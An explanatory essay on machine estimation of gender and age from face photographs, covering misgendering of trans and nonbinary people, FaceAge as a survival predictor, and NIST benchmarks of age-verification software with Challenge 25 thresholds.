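Unlike older classifiers, a vision-language model can answer "nonbinary" because it writes its answer in words. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave the model InternVL2-8B four options: "female", "male", "nonbinary" and "unclear/cannot tell". The model chose "nonbinary" for 332 of 5,675,715 figures in computer-generated pictures, or about one in 17,000. The figures were not real people, so no answer could be right or wrong about their identity, but the result is what one would expect if "nonbinary" is hardly ever the most likely answer for a given appearance.

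Some of the reluctance could also come from the text used to train such models. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI's limited understanding of gender puts health equity at risk*, language models rarely predict "nonbinary" or "transgender" as a person's gender. In some models, "nonbinary" was a less likely word for a person than "windscreen".

A small pilot for *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* tested androgynous faces. An image generator produced male, female and androgynous versions of the same photographs, 36 of each, and a model answered multiple-choice questions about the person's education and salary. Its answers about education for the androgynous faces were almost the same as for the women's faces, and differed more from those for the men's. The title of *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations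 Under Ambiguous Input* suggests the opposite, a lean away from "female" when the input is ambiguous. The two results need not conflict, because that study measures a model's internal processing and the pilot measured a model's answers. The pilot's researchers stress that it concerns gender presentation, not identity.

*Refusal as silence* (2026) asked GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, to classify people in pictures as male or female, and varied whether the user was presented as male, female, nonbinary or transgender. It found that how often the model refused depended on the user's stated identity, even though the pictures and the task stayed the same.

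These experiments show which answers the models favour, but they do not provide an error rate to compare with those from Instagram. To calculate one, researchers would need photographs of people who have stated their own gender and given permission for the photographs to be used.

### Being misgendered by a machine

Most participants interviewed by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) thought that being misgendered by software would be worse than being misgendered by a person. According to *Decoding faces* (Beretta, Voto and Rozera, 2024), the participants felt that software would add to the invalidation of everyday misgendering. Several found the prospect especially distressing because people expect technology to be objective and precise.

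To observe reactions to an actual label, Beretta and colleagues built a web application that photographed each participant's face, classified it as a man's or a woman's, and then asked how much discomfort the participant felt on a scale from 1 to 10. Participants also rated how far they agreed that misgendering by a machine is worse than misgendering by a human, that it is better, and that there is no difference. The first statement received the most "strongly agree" responses, and the other two had similar levels of support.

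The survey is weak evidence, and Beretta and colleagues call its findings preliminary. The paper does not give the number of participants. People who agreed that machine misgendering is worse also tended to agree that it is better. The paper describes this as consistency, but the two statements contradict each other, so some participants may have misread the questions or agreed with whatever they saw. In one place the paper reports less discomfort among people who make an effort to express their gender through their face, but in another it suggests more. The classifier was trained on only 2,000 selected CelebA pictures and performed erratically on new ones. It also had no correct answer for a nonbinary participant.

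Captions from the Instagram test give some idea of what such labels could mean to people. One trans woman complained that someone in a store had called her "sir" after she had spent an hour getting ready. Three of the four classifiers labelled her photograph "male". Another wrote that she was having a hard day because of dysphoria (distress about one's gendered body or how others treat it). The services gave her photograph labels such as "lady" and "girl", which Scheuerman and colleagues suggest could be affirming. But neither woman saw the labels, so how they would have reacted is a guess.

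The evidence supports the conclusion that many people would mind being misgendered by software, and it includes plausible reasons why, but it does not establish that machines do more harm than people. Quaresmini and Zanotti point to one difference that does not depend on surveys, which is that most classifiers give people no way to correct them. If a shop assistant calls someone "sir", that person can object, and the assistant can apologise and use another word.

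### Proposed repairs

A third category makes a correct answer possible for nonbinary people. Beretta and colleagues report that a classifier with a nonbinary category, built in 2020, was 91.97 percent accurate. That figure is a poor guide to how the category would work in a general population, where few people are nonbinary. A hypothetical classifier might recognise 92 percent of nonbinary people and wrongly apply the label to only 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 Canadians, it would correctly label about 125 nonbinary people but also mislabel roughly 1,000 men and women. Only one in nine people with the label would be nonbinary. A stricter threshold would mislabel fewer men and women but miss more nonbinary people.

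Adding a separate "transgender" category would create other problems. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), which examines voice recordings, points out that listing "transgender" beside "male" and "female" can imply that trans men are not men. The categories also overlap, since some people describe themselves as trans, nonbinary and masculine. If the software learned to recognise transgender people, it could reveal that they are transgender without their consent. Scheuerman and colleagues warn developers about this risk and the discrimination that could follow.

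A scale from masculine to feminine reduces the errors that come from forcing an ambiguous appearance into one of two groups. If the scale refers to presentation, it also describes something a picture can show. But the middle of the scale does not mean "nonbinary", because nonbinary people, men and women can all appear anywhere on it. Clarifai placed the young woman beside the statue almost exactly in the middle. Three services classified an agender person in a T-shirt reading "not cis" as "male", and Amazon classified the same person as "female".

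Allowing an "uncertain" answer reduces the number of wrong labels, because the software doesn't label the faces it is least confident about. This can greatly lower published error rates. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the *Gender Shades* test, counting only answers with more than 99 percent confidence. In the repeat test, which counted every answer, the rate was 17 percent. In the 2017 results, IBM's confidence was lowest for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would have left them unlabeled more often than other groups.

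Classifiers still make confident errors. Clarifai labelled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket "masculine" with a score of 0.951. A trans man who looks like many women may get an equally confident wrong label. An "uncertain" result also doesn't identify a person as nonbinary. In the study that counted 332 "nonbinary" answers, researchers inspected a sample of pictures in which the model had found no recognizable gender. The pictures mostly showed figures that were blurred, distant or hidden by shadow or clothing, along with infants and non-human creatures.

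More diverse training data works best against the errors that *Gender Shades* measured. If a program has seen too few dark-skinned women, adding pictures of them can bring its labels closer to what people see. Adding pictures of transgender people who have stated their gender could also help, for example by teaching a program not to label bearded trans men "female". It could also make the program more likely to choose "male" for appearances that are common among trans men but rare among women. But when a trans man looks like many women, the added pictures do not remove the irreducible error. Collecting such pictures can also raise problems of consent. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied face collection from pictures on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use.

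Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that developers consider dropping gender and labelling visible features such as beards, makeup and clothing instead. A lipstick advertiser would then reach people who wear makeup, whatever their gender. The software could still mistake a shadow for a beard, but anyone could check for that error by looking at the picture.

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a button for correcting the label. Of these repairs, only this one can supply a person's gender identity, because the information comes from the person. The person must be present and willing to answer, so the button does not help with faces in old films or crowds. The proposal also does not explain why the software should guess first instead of asking. Some people would have nothing to enter because they reject classification by gender entirely. Quaresmini and Zanotti call such cases "non-categorizable" and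 set them aside.

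## Apparent, chronological and biological age

A woman has her photograph taken on her 60th birthday. Forty strangers guess her age from it, and their guesses average 67. FaceAge, a program tested on cancer patients, estimates 65.

If a 60-year-old woman looks 67, a caption can correctly say so, but a caption that gives her age as 67 is wrong by seven years, as her birth certificate proves. The gap between her apparent and actual age may still be useful to a doctor who knows her date of birth, because people who look old for their age tend to die somewhat earlier.

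Unlike gender identity, age is nearly always on record, so researchers can check an estimate, although the record doesn't make age any easier to judge from a face. Age is also a number, so an estimate can be nearly right. Researchers summarise the errors using the mean absolute error, which ignores their direction, and the bias, which averages them with their signs included. A program that overestimates one person's age by seven years and underestimates another's by seven has a mean absolute error of seven years and a bias of zero.

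### 7,591 faces and 260,659 guesses

Most face datasets record either how old people are or how old they look. *Apparent and real age estimation in still images with deep residual regressors* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) introduced APPA-REAL, the first dataset with both. It contains 7,591 faces of known age and 260,659 guesses of their ages, collected over the internet. The apparent age of a face is the plain average of its guesses.

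ChaLearn, which organises machine-learning competitions, distributes the data on a web page titled *APPA-REAL DATABASE*. The page gives about 38 guesses per face (the totals work out at 34) and a standard error of 0.3 years. The standard error is the typical amount by which the average guess would change if other people from the same crowd had guessed. It equals the standard deviation of the guesses divided by the square root of their number, so a standard error of 0.3 years would require a standard deviation of only 0.3 × √38 ≈ 1.8 years. That seems too small, because Foitos and colleagues' networks, which apparently learned from the same guesses, estimated a standard deviation of about 4.2 years, which would give a standard error of 4.2 / √38 ≈ 0.7 years.

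On either figure, another 38 strangers would put the woman at about 67 again, and so would thousands more.

Averages like this are still good estimates of real age. In 2017 the crowd's average was about 0.7 years closer to people's real ages than the estimates from the best program that Agustsson and colleagues trained. But real age was not the best predictor of apparent age, presumably because a picture is better evidence of how old someone looks than a date of birth.

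### Why a guess can be a better label than a birthday

A developer who wants to predict real age would normally train a program on real ages. On APPA-REAL, training on apparent ages worked better. To see why, write the two labels for a picture x as

real age = g(x) + d

apparent age = g(x) + b(x) + e

Here g(x) is the average real age of people who look like the person in the picture, and d is the difference between that average and this person's real age. The term b(x) is the error that guessers share about such faces, and e is the small random error left after averaging their guesses.

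Suppose a woman is 60, the crowd guesses 67, and women with faces like hers are 66 on average. Her real age is six years below that average (d = −6), but nothing in the picture shows this difference, so the best possible estimate is 66. The crowd's answer is only one year above that, so as a label it is a better guide to such faces than her real age.

Over many pictures the values of d cancel out, because someone else with a similar face will be 72. But APPA-REAL has only 4,113 training pictures, and few of those faces can resemble hers. The crowd's shared error in guessing ages doesn't cancel out, however many pictures there are. Guessed ages should therefore be better labels than birth dates in small collections, but worse in very large ones.

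In *From Apparent to Real Age*, Clapes, Bilici and colleagues (2018) used a simple network to estimate real age. Its average error was 13.6 years after training on people's guesses of age and 14.6 after training on real ages. In *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019) used a stronger network, and the corresponding errors were 9.2 and 10.4 years. When they redesigned its last layers, the errors fell to 7.5 and 7.9 years, so the most accurate network benefited least from training on guesses.

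Agustsson and colleagues trained one network to predict apparent age and a second to predict the correction needed to get from that estimate to the real age, then added the two outputs. For the woman, the first would ideally return 67 and the second −7. But the second could return −7 only if her face had some feature that is common among people who look older than they are, such as sun-damaged skin. Otherwise it would return the average correction for similar faces, perhaps −1.

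### Gender, ethnicity and makeup

Clapes and colleagues also added labels for gender, ethnicity, makeup and expression to APPA-REAL, and found that some of these attributes consistently biased people's age guesses. For example, people overestimated women's ages, so the researchers lowered their program's estimates for women, according to Jacques Junior and colleagues.

Jacques Junior and colleagues instead gave the attributes to the network along with the picture. The table shows the average errors of their final version, in years:

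| People pictured | Share of training pictures | Error on real age | Error on apparent age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 51% | 6.55 | 6.27 |
| Women | 49% | 8.11 | 5.99 |
| Asian | 10% | 6.59 | 5.36 |
| Caucasian | 87% | 7.40 | 6.21 |
| Afro-American | 3% | 7.73 | 5.30 |
| Neutral expression | 35% | 6.99 | 6.16 |
| Happy expression | 18% | 7.58 | 6.11 |
| No makeup | 72% | 7.33 | 6.92 |
| Makeup | 20% | 7.35 | 4.61 |

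These errors are given as sizes, so they don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low. The network predicted the crowd's guesses slightly better for women than for men, but its error on real age was about a year and a half larger for women. Women's faces were apparently no harder to read, but they indicated real age less accurately.

The network's low errors on apparent age for Asian and Afro-American faces show only that it closely matched people's guesses, which may have been wrong. They don't support the inference by Jacques Junior and colleagues that people perceive these ages more accurately. The attributes added little. In an earlier version of the network, trained on guessed ages, they reduced the error on real age from 7.52 to 7.48 years.

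Puc, Štruc and Grm, in *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models*, tested ready-made age-estimation programs on two collections of face pictures. The average error on APPA-REAL was 7.0 years for men and 7.9 for women, but on UTKFace it was about 8.5 for both. Errors for Black people were the largest of any racial group on APPA-REAL but among the smallest on UTKFace, so the choice of pictures probably mattered more than race.

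Puc and colleagues suggest that makeup may partly explain the larger errors for women, but the table above offers little support for this. If nearly all the men wore no makeup, and the test pictures had the same mix of people as the training pictures, the error for women without makeup would be about 9 years, compared with 7.35 for people with makeup. However, women without makeup may include more girls and old women, whose ages could be harder to estimate for other reasons.

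Makeup can still change an individual estimate. Chen and colleagues also studied women who used makeup to look younger or older, and concluded that cosmetics could confound age-estimation software. Foundation might lower the 60-year-old's apparent age from 67 to 63, and the caption "looks 63" would then be correct for the new photograph.

### Smiles and older faces

The most detailed comparison of people and software comes from Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*. They used 480 photographs of 240 people, each with a neutral face and a smile. Thirty students guessed the ages, seeing each person only once, and 21 programs, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, estimated them. In years, the results average out as follows:

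| Age of the people pictured | Students' error | Programs' error | Students' bias | Programs' bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 4.8 | 5.4 | +2.2 | +3.2 |
| 40–60 | 6.5 | 5.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 60–80 | 7.2 | 8.9 | −3.2 | −6.5 |

Both the students' and the programs' estimates were skewed towards middle age, as expected when a face doesn't clearly show a person's age. The skew was stronger for the programs, especially for older people. Five programs never returned an age above 69, but the pattern remained when Ganel and colleagues excluded them.

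Because of this pull, the woman may look more than seven years older than her peers. If strangers typically guess 58 for people of 60, a guess seven years too high means she looks nine years older than her peers do.

Smiling made young adults look 1.1 years older to the students and 2.4 years older to the programs, probably because it wrinkles the skin around the eyes. In related experiments, people guessed higher ages for smiling faces but afterwards believed they had guessed lower ones. The programs' similar errors suggest that the effect comes from the picture rather than from beliefs about smiling. Among people over 60, smiling did not change the students' average guess and lowered the programs' estimates by about a year. Jacques Junior and colleagues cite an earlier study for the opposite claim, that people underestimate the ages of happy faces.

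The direction of the gender bias also varies. With neutral expressions, the programs underestimated the ages of women over 60 by 6.6 years and men over 60 by 5.1 years. Lowering every woman's estimate, as Clapes and colleagues did for APPA-REAL, would have increased the error for these women.

### Newer programs, and what counts as an error

Suppose three strangers guess that a 60-year-old is 62, 67 and 72. Their errors are 2, 7 and 12 years, which average 7. If all three had guessed 67, the average error would also be 7, although they would agree perfectly. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring each guess's distance from the average guess instead of from the real age. The average distance is 3.3 years for the first set of guesses and 0 for the second.

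They applied the measure to the students' guesses and to those of 70 people recruited online, who judged a new set of faces spread evenly from age 18 to 89. In both groups, disagreement grew with the age of the face up to about 60 and then shrank, so the woman is at the age where strangers disagree most. Ganel and colleagues conclude that people judge old faces more accurately than researchers had assumed. It would be safer to say "more consistently", because the ordinary error kept rising with age, and observers who all guess 70 for a man of 80 agree perfectly but are ten years off.

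The new measure is also less suited to comparing programs. Judging by the published figures, a program's score is its distance from the average of all ten programs tested, so a good program among poor ones would score badly. The ordinary errors on the 240 neutral faces are more informative. The table gives them in years, with the bias in brackets, for four of the programs and for the students:

| Estimates from | Ages 20–39 | Ages 40–59 | Ages 60–79 |
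|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.4 (+1.6) | 6.4 (−0.5) | 7.1 (−3.2) |
| DEX (2015) | 2.7 (−0.9) | 4.1 (−3.0) | 7.7 (−7.6) |
| DeepFace (2021) | 4.9 (+4.4) | 7.4 (−7.0) | 21.0 (−21.0) |
| MiVOLO v2 (2024) | 2.8 (+1.7) | 3.5 (+1.3) | 3.3 (−1.4) |
| FaceAge (2025) | 7.3 (+6.4) | 8.1 (+5.2) | 5.8 (+1.3) |

Ganel and colleagues report that people still estimate age more accurately than software for faces over 70. This holds only for the average across programs, which DeepFace worsens by estimating 70-year-olds to be about 50. MiVOLO v2's error on the oldest group was less than half that of the student participants.

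Commercial software has improved as well. In *Facial age estimation in AIs*, Aizic, Yam and Ganel ran 12 programs on the same faces in 2022 and again in 2025. Nine had smaller errors the second time, and both the pull towards middle age and the effect of smiling had weakened. These comparisons do not include general vision-language models, and the 2022 and 2026 studies used only white faces.

### Looking old and dying sooner

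The 2017 paper on APPA-REAL calls a person's actual age "real (biological) age", but doctors distinguish chronological age from biological age. Candidate measures of biological age include chemical marks on DNA, blood tests and scans. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* describes a program that estimated age from brain scans of 669 older adults. For each year that the estimate exceeded a person's actual age, the death rate was 6 percent higher.

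Apparent age is a much cheaper candidate measure of biological age. In a Danish study by Christensen and colleagues (2009), observers guessed the ages of twins from photographs, and the older-looking twin tended to die first. Twins have the same date of birth, so chronological age cannot explain why one looks older. Identical twins also share their genes, which rules out many inherited differences in looks. Ganel and colleagues cite the twin results along with a study of people of about the same age, in which those who looked older also had DNA with more signs of aging.

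So a doctor could learn something from the strangers' guess of 67 that the date of birth doesn't show, but not why she looks 67. Smoking ages the skin and shortens life. An illness that had already made one twin look tired in the photograph might shorten life too. Years of sun can wrinkle a face with much less effect on the rest of the body.

### FaceAge

In *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) replaced the observers with a program. They trained it on 56,304 pictures from IMDB-WIKI, the collection of celebrity photographs with calculated ages. Nobody had measured the celebrities' biological ages, so the researchers assumed that the celebrities were in average health, with biological ages close to their chronological ages, and trained the program to predict chronological age. For people aged 60 and over, it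 was off by 4.1 years on average.

FaceAge is an ordinary age estimator whose errors doctors may be able to use. If it estimates that a 60-year-old woman is 65, an engineer would record a five-year error, while Bontempi and colleagues would take it as a sign that her body has aged faster than usual.

To find out whether errors in FaceAge's age estimates are related to health, researchers ran the program on photographs of 6,196 cancer patients and compared the estimates with how long the patients lived. In a group of 4,906 Dutch patients with various cancers, each additional ten years of estimated age was associated with a 15 percent higher death rate (a hazard ratio of 1.15) among patients of the same actual age, sex and tumour group. The hazard ratio was also 1.15 for 573 patients with chest cancers in Boston and 1.12 for 717 with advanced cancer, after adjustment for other medical factors.

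If the woman had cancer, her death rate would be about 7 percent higher than that of a similar patient of 60 with a FaceAge of 60, with a margin of error from 3 to 12 percent. Her FaceAge is five years above her real age, so the Dutch ratio of 1.15 per decade is raised to the power of 0.5, which gives 1.07. Without adjustment the Dutch ratio was 1.43, so much of the raw association arose because older patients look older, or because patients with different cancers differ in other ways. Among the 737 Dutch patients with lung cancer, no clear association remained after adjustment for age and sex.

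It is also unclear what a normal FaceAge is. The cancer patients' estimates averaged 4.8 years above their real ages, compared with 0.35 years for presumably healthy people in UTKFace. But the hospital had also photographed 535 patients with benign or very early growths, and their estimates were too high by a median of 3.4 years, against 4.6 for the cancer patients. Some of the gap may come from the photographs, since clinic staff took them without professional lighting, while the program was trained on film stills and publicity photographs. The woman's estimate was five years too high, less than two years more than the median for the patients with benign or very early growths.

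In another experiment, doctors predicted which of 100 patients with advanced cancer would live for six months. Using a photograph alone, they and two researchers ranked a survivor above a non-survivor 61 percent of the time. The doctors reached 74 percent when they also had the medical chart, and 80 percent when they had the output of a risk model that included FaceAge. The model alone reached 81 percent. Bontempi and colleagues present this as evidence that FaceAge improves doctors' predictions, but the model also used the diagnosis, hospital admissions and other clinical facts. A fairer test would also have given the doctors the same model without FaceAge.

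The genetic evidence for FaceAge is weaker. In a sample of 146 patients, one of 22 genes linked to cell ageing was associated with FaceAge, at a threshold that allows about one in four findings to be false.

### Later tests of FaceAge

Much of the same team ran the program on 670 patients aged 60 and over who had received precise radiation treatment for early lung cancer. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* (Lee, Haugg and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard ratio of 1.39 per ten years of FaceAge, with a margin of error from 1.13 to 1.71. Once they accounted for FaceAge and the medical factors, chronological age made no clear difference. At that ratio, the woman's five years would mean a death rate about 18 percent higher.

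The association is too weak to predict how long an individual will live. Even combined with a measure of lung function, FaceAge ranked patients by survival correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Patients who were less able to carry out everyday activities died at 2.4 times the rate of the others, so a doctor would learn more from asking a patient about those activities than from FaceAge.

Lee and colleagues also calculated each patient's "lung age". For a woman, the formula is

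lung age = 3.56 × height in inches − 40 × litres of air breathed out in one second − 77.28

If the 60-year-old is 64 inches tall and breathes out 1.8 litres, her lung age is 79. Among the patients, lung age and FaceAge were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match). Both were associated with survival, so they seem to measure different parts of ageing. A doctor recording a single "biological age" for her would have to choose between her FaceAge of 65 and her lung age of 79.

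The patients were 95 percent white and came from clinics linked to one cancer centre. Lee and colleagues did not account for sun exposure or cosmetic procedures, and they warn that life insurers could misuse the program. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* gives some support for their results, having found earlier that people whose faces another program rated as old for their age were more likely to die from any cause.

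A more recent approach uses two photographs of the same patient, taken at different times. *Face age could predict cancer survival* reports that, among 2,276 cancer patients, those whose FaceAge rose faster between visits survived for less time. Comparing two estimates removes any constant error, such as when a face has always looked five years too old, but it combines the random errors of both. If each estimate varies by 2 years because of lighting or expression, their difference varies by about 2.8 years, which could hide a real change over six months.

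Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that developed FaceAge, plans trials that follow new patients over time. It has also opened a website where anyone can upload a photograph and get a FaceAge estimate. If the website uses the version that Ganel and colleagues tested, a healthy 45-year-old can expect an estimate of about 50.

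## Age checks and women-only apps: decisions about one person

Someone can ignore a FaceAge estimate that is five years too high. But if a shop or website uses a similar estimate to decide whom to let in, the same error can admit a child, and an estimate that is too low can turn an adult away.

### From an estimate to a decision

To turn an estimate into a decision, an operator picks a threshold and admits everyone whose estimated age is at or above it. Suppose a program's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 years. Its mean absolute error is then 3 × √(2/π), or about 2.4 years, which is close to the best that current software achieves. A person of age a passes a threshold T with probability

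P(pass) = Φ((a − T) / 3)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If T is 18, a person who has just turned 17 passes whenever the program overestimates by at least a year. That happens 37 percent of the time.

Operators therefore usually set the threshold above the legal age and ask for other evidence from anyone whose estimated age is below the threshold. They call the gap a buffer. For a legal age of 18, the buffer is usually seven years. This policy is called Challenge 25, after the practice in British shops of asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification.

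| Exact age | Passes a threshold of 18 | Passes a threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 50% | 1% |
| 22 | 91% | 16% |
| 25 | 99% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The buffer keeps out nearly all the 17-year-olds, but it also stops 84 percent of 22-year-olds, who are entitled to enter. Better estimates allow a smaller buffer. To let through only 1 percent of people who have just turned 17, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above 17. This puts the threshold at age 24 for this program and 21.7 for one with a standard deviation of 2 years.

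The example assumes that each error is independent, but much of the error recurs whenever the same person is checked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran age-estimation software on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, report that the first six programs they tested nearly always overestimated his age, often by about five years and for years at a time. The researchers could not explain why. The estimates also changed by an average of one to three years from one day's picture to the next, although he kept the same pose.

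Suppose a 17-year-old has a face like Kalina's, with age estimates that average 22 and vary from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Each picture has a 2.3 percent chance of producing an estimate of 25 or more. If the variations are independent, the chance that at least one of ten pictures does so is 21 percent. For a 17-year-old whose estimates average 17, ten attempts would almost never produce an estimate that high. The teenagers who get through are therefore mostly those who look old for their age, and a site that allows unlimited attempts lets in more of them.

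NIST's evaluation does not cover repeated attempts, disguises or cosmetics. But in a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, the age estimates changed from frame to frame even while he sat still, and they tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

### What NIST's tests show

Developers anywhere can send NIST a program free of charge. NIST runs it on pictures that the developers never see, from four government collections:

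| Collection | Pictures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Visa photographs from US consular offices in Mexico | 6.2 million | Mostly taken live, small |
| Border crossings into the United States | 2.7 million | Webcam, often off-angle or badly lit |
| Police mug shots | 1.5 million | Standard equipment, only the year of birth known |
| Applications at US immigration offices | 1.1 million | Frontal, plain background, no glasses |

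NIST used the same visa photographs in 2014, so the results can be compared over time. The best program in 2014 had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67 percent of the pictures. The lowest error was 3.1 years in NIST's next results, published in May 2024, and 2.6 years in the August 2025 edition, which covers 33 programs. The company Regula made the program with the 2.6-year error. But none of the 33 programs was more accurate than the best 2014 program on more than about two-thirds of the pictures.

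Errors tend to grow with age and are usually larger for women, though the size of both effects depends on the program. These are the mean absolute errors, in years, of four programs from the 2025 edition on the immigration application photographs:

| Program | Women 18–30 | Men 18–30 | Women 51–80 | Men 51–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Innovatrics | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
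| Yoti | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Youverse | 3.7 | 3.3 | 12.3 | 9.7 |

Youverse's large errors for older people matter little at a bar, because a 70-year-old estimated to be 58 still gets in. If the program were used to check who qualifies for a pensioner discount, the same error could deny that person the discount.

NIST also compares people by birthplace, as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. In *FATE*, a set of slides on the evaluation, Hanaoka (2025) reports average errors for people aged 14 to 30 in good-quality photographs, ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Some of these errors have since fallen. After the February 2026 update, Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported a new low of 2.5 years for South Asian women.

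The average error is a poor guide to how well a program keeps teenagers out. On the application photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, Innovatrics' newer program had a smaller average error than Idemia's, 2.3 years against 2.6. But it estimated that 4.8 percent of 17-year-olds were 25 or over, compared with 1.9 percent for Idemia's. An age check can still work with many small errors and even large underestimates of teenagers' ages. Large overestimates let teenagers through, but they add little to the average if they are rare.

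### Challenge 25 in practice

NIST counts a false positive when someone under the legal age gets an estimate at or above the threshold. The lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 was 4.7 percent in May 2024, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, and 1.9 percent by August 2025. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in the May 15, 2026 results was 1.7 percent, plus or minus one percentage point, for a program by the German company Dermalog. The first two figures are for 17-year-olds in the application photographs, and the third probably is too.

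The best result is still about four times the 0.4 percent in the worked example. Part of the difference is because 17-year-olds are 17 and a half on average, and at that age the example gives 0.6 percent. The rest suggests that large overestimates are more common than in a bell curve, which would happen if some people consistently look much older than they are.

Regula's program, one of the most accurate in the 2025 edition, shows how much the result depends on the person. It let through 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds overall and stopped about 73 percent of 22-year-olds, but neither figure describes every group:

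| Born in | Women aged 17 who pass | Men aged 17 who pass | Women aged 22 stopped | Men aged 22 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 7% | 0.3% | 57% | 63% |
| West Africa | 9% | 3% | 54% | 67% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.2% | 81% | 89% |
| South-East Asia | 2% | 1.1% | 69% | 84% |
| South Asia | 3% | 0.7% | 74% | 78% |
| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 76% | 87% |

Some of the percentages for 17-year-olds are uncertain (the one for West African women has a margin of error of three points), but the pattern is clear enough. The program tends to give higher ages to women born in Africa, so it protects fewer of the girls and inconveniences fewer of the women. It does the reverse for men born in East Asia.

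A separate threshold for each group could even out these rates. But the operator would have to ask for each person's sex and origin or have software guess them from the same face. If the software guessed, a woman misclassified as a man would also get the wrong threshold.

Picture quality also affects the error rate. Yoti's newest program in the 2025 edition put 5.6 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 at 25 or over on application photographs, and 19.7 percent on the border webcam pictures. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom may well be closer to the webcam pictures. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, September 2026) makes a similar point about rankings, which shift with the ages, groups, image resolution and thresholds a buyer cares about.

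To compare programs by a single number, Hanaoka and colleagues average the false positive rates of different ages, weighted by how likely people of each age are to try to get in. They assume, for illustration, that 60 percent of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1 percent of 13-year-olds. The formula they print does the opposite and gives the youngest the most weight, and their results appear to follow the formula. For Regula's program with a threshold of 25, they report 0.3 percent. With the weights they describe, and equal numbers of people at each age from 14 to 17, the average is

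(1 × 2.4 + 0.37 × 1.2 + 0.14 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 1.56 = 1.9 percent

A buyer who relied on the published figure would therefore expect about one-sixth of the false positives that the assumptions imply.

### Adults who get stopped

Hanaoka and colleagues also estimate how many adults a check would stop. With Regula's program and a legal age of 18, the shares are as follows, if people of every age from 18 to 71 are equally likely to use the system:

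| Threshold | Adults stopped |
|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% |
| 25 | 12.6% |
| 28 | 19.0% |
| 31 | 25.5% |

Young adults would face almost all of the extra checks. At a threshold of 25, the same program would stop about 78 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds but only 5 percent of 30-year-olds. A nightclub would therefore have to check most of its customers some other way, while a wine merchant, whose customers tend to be older, might have to do so for only a few.

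A program that stops few adults may still work poorly because it also lets many minors through. At a threshold of 25, the program from Viante.AI stopped only 3.6 percent of adults, the lowest share of any program, but it also let through 37 percent of 17-year-olds.

Hanaoka and colleagues count it as an error of the system when Challenge 25 stops a 22-year-old, since the buffer exists only because the age estimates are imperfect. They therefore reject the objection that a 22-year-old should expect to show identification, as in a shop. Their view seems right, because the law gives a 22-year-old the same right to buy a beer as a 60-year-old.

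### The case for checking faces

The alternatives have drawbacks too. A person who shows an identity document to prove their age usually also reveals their name, exact date of birth and document number, and some people have no document. A face check needs only a camera, and the operator can delete the picture as soon as the program returns an estimate.

It is also fast. On one processor core, the programs in the 2025 edition took 0.03 to 1.2 seconds per picture. It may be more accurate than the quick human judgment it replaces, since the best programs in Ganel and colleagues' tests judged young adults' ages better than the students did.

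A wide buffer makes the task fairly easy, because the software only has to pick out people who are clearly old enough, not tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Most adults over 30 can then enter without showing anything, and the rest are no worse off than if the operator had asked everyone for a document, as long as the operator accepts other evidence promptly.

Privacy still depends on the operator deleting the pictures, and customers can't check whether it does. The privacy benefit goes mostly to older adults, because young adults often have to show a document anyway.

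Giving the program an earlier photograph of the same person, along with their age when it was taken, can reduce the error. Hanaoka's slides show that this cut the average error of Idemia's program from 3.0 to 2.0 years. The earlier photograph shows whether the person tends to look older or younger than they are, which a single photograph cannot show. But somebody has to hold a dated photograph and a reliable age for that person, so the check loses much of its privacy advantage, and a service that already had a reliable date of birth could use that instead.

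### Age checks on social media and adult sites

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Under the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024, platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. The Act doesn't require face checks, but platforms can't insist on a government identity document without offering a reasonable alternative, and estimating age from a face is an obvious one.

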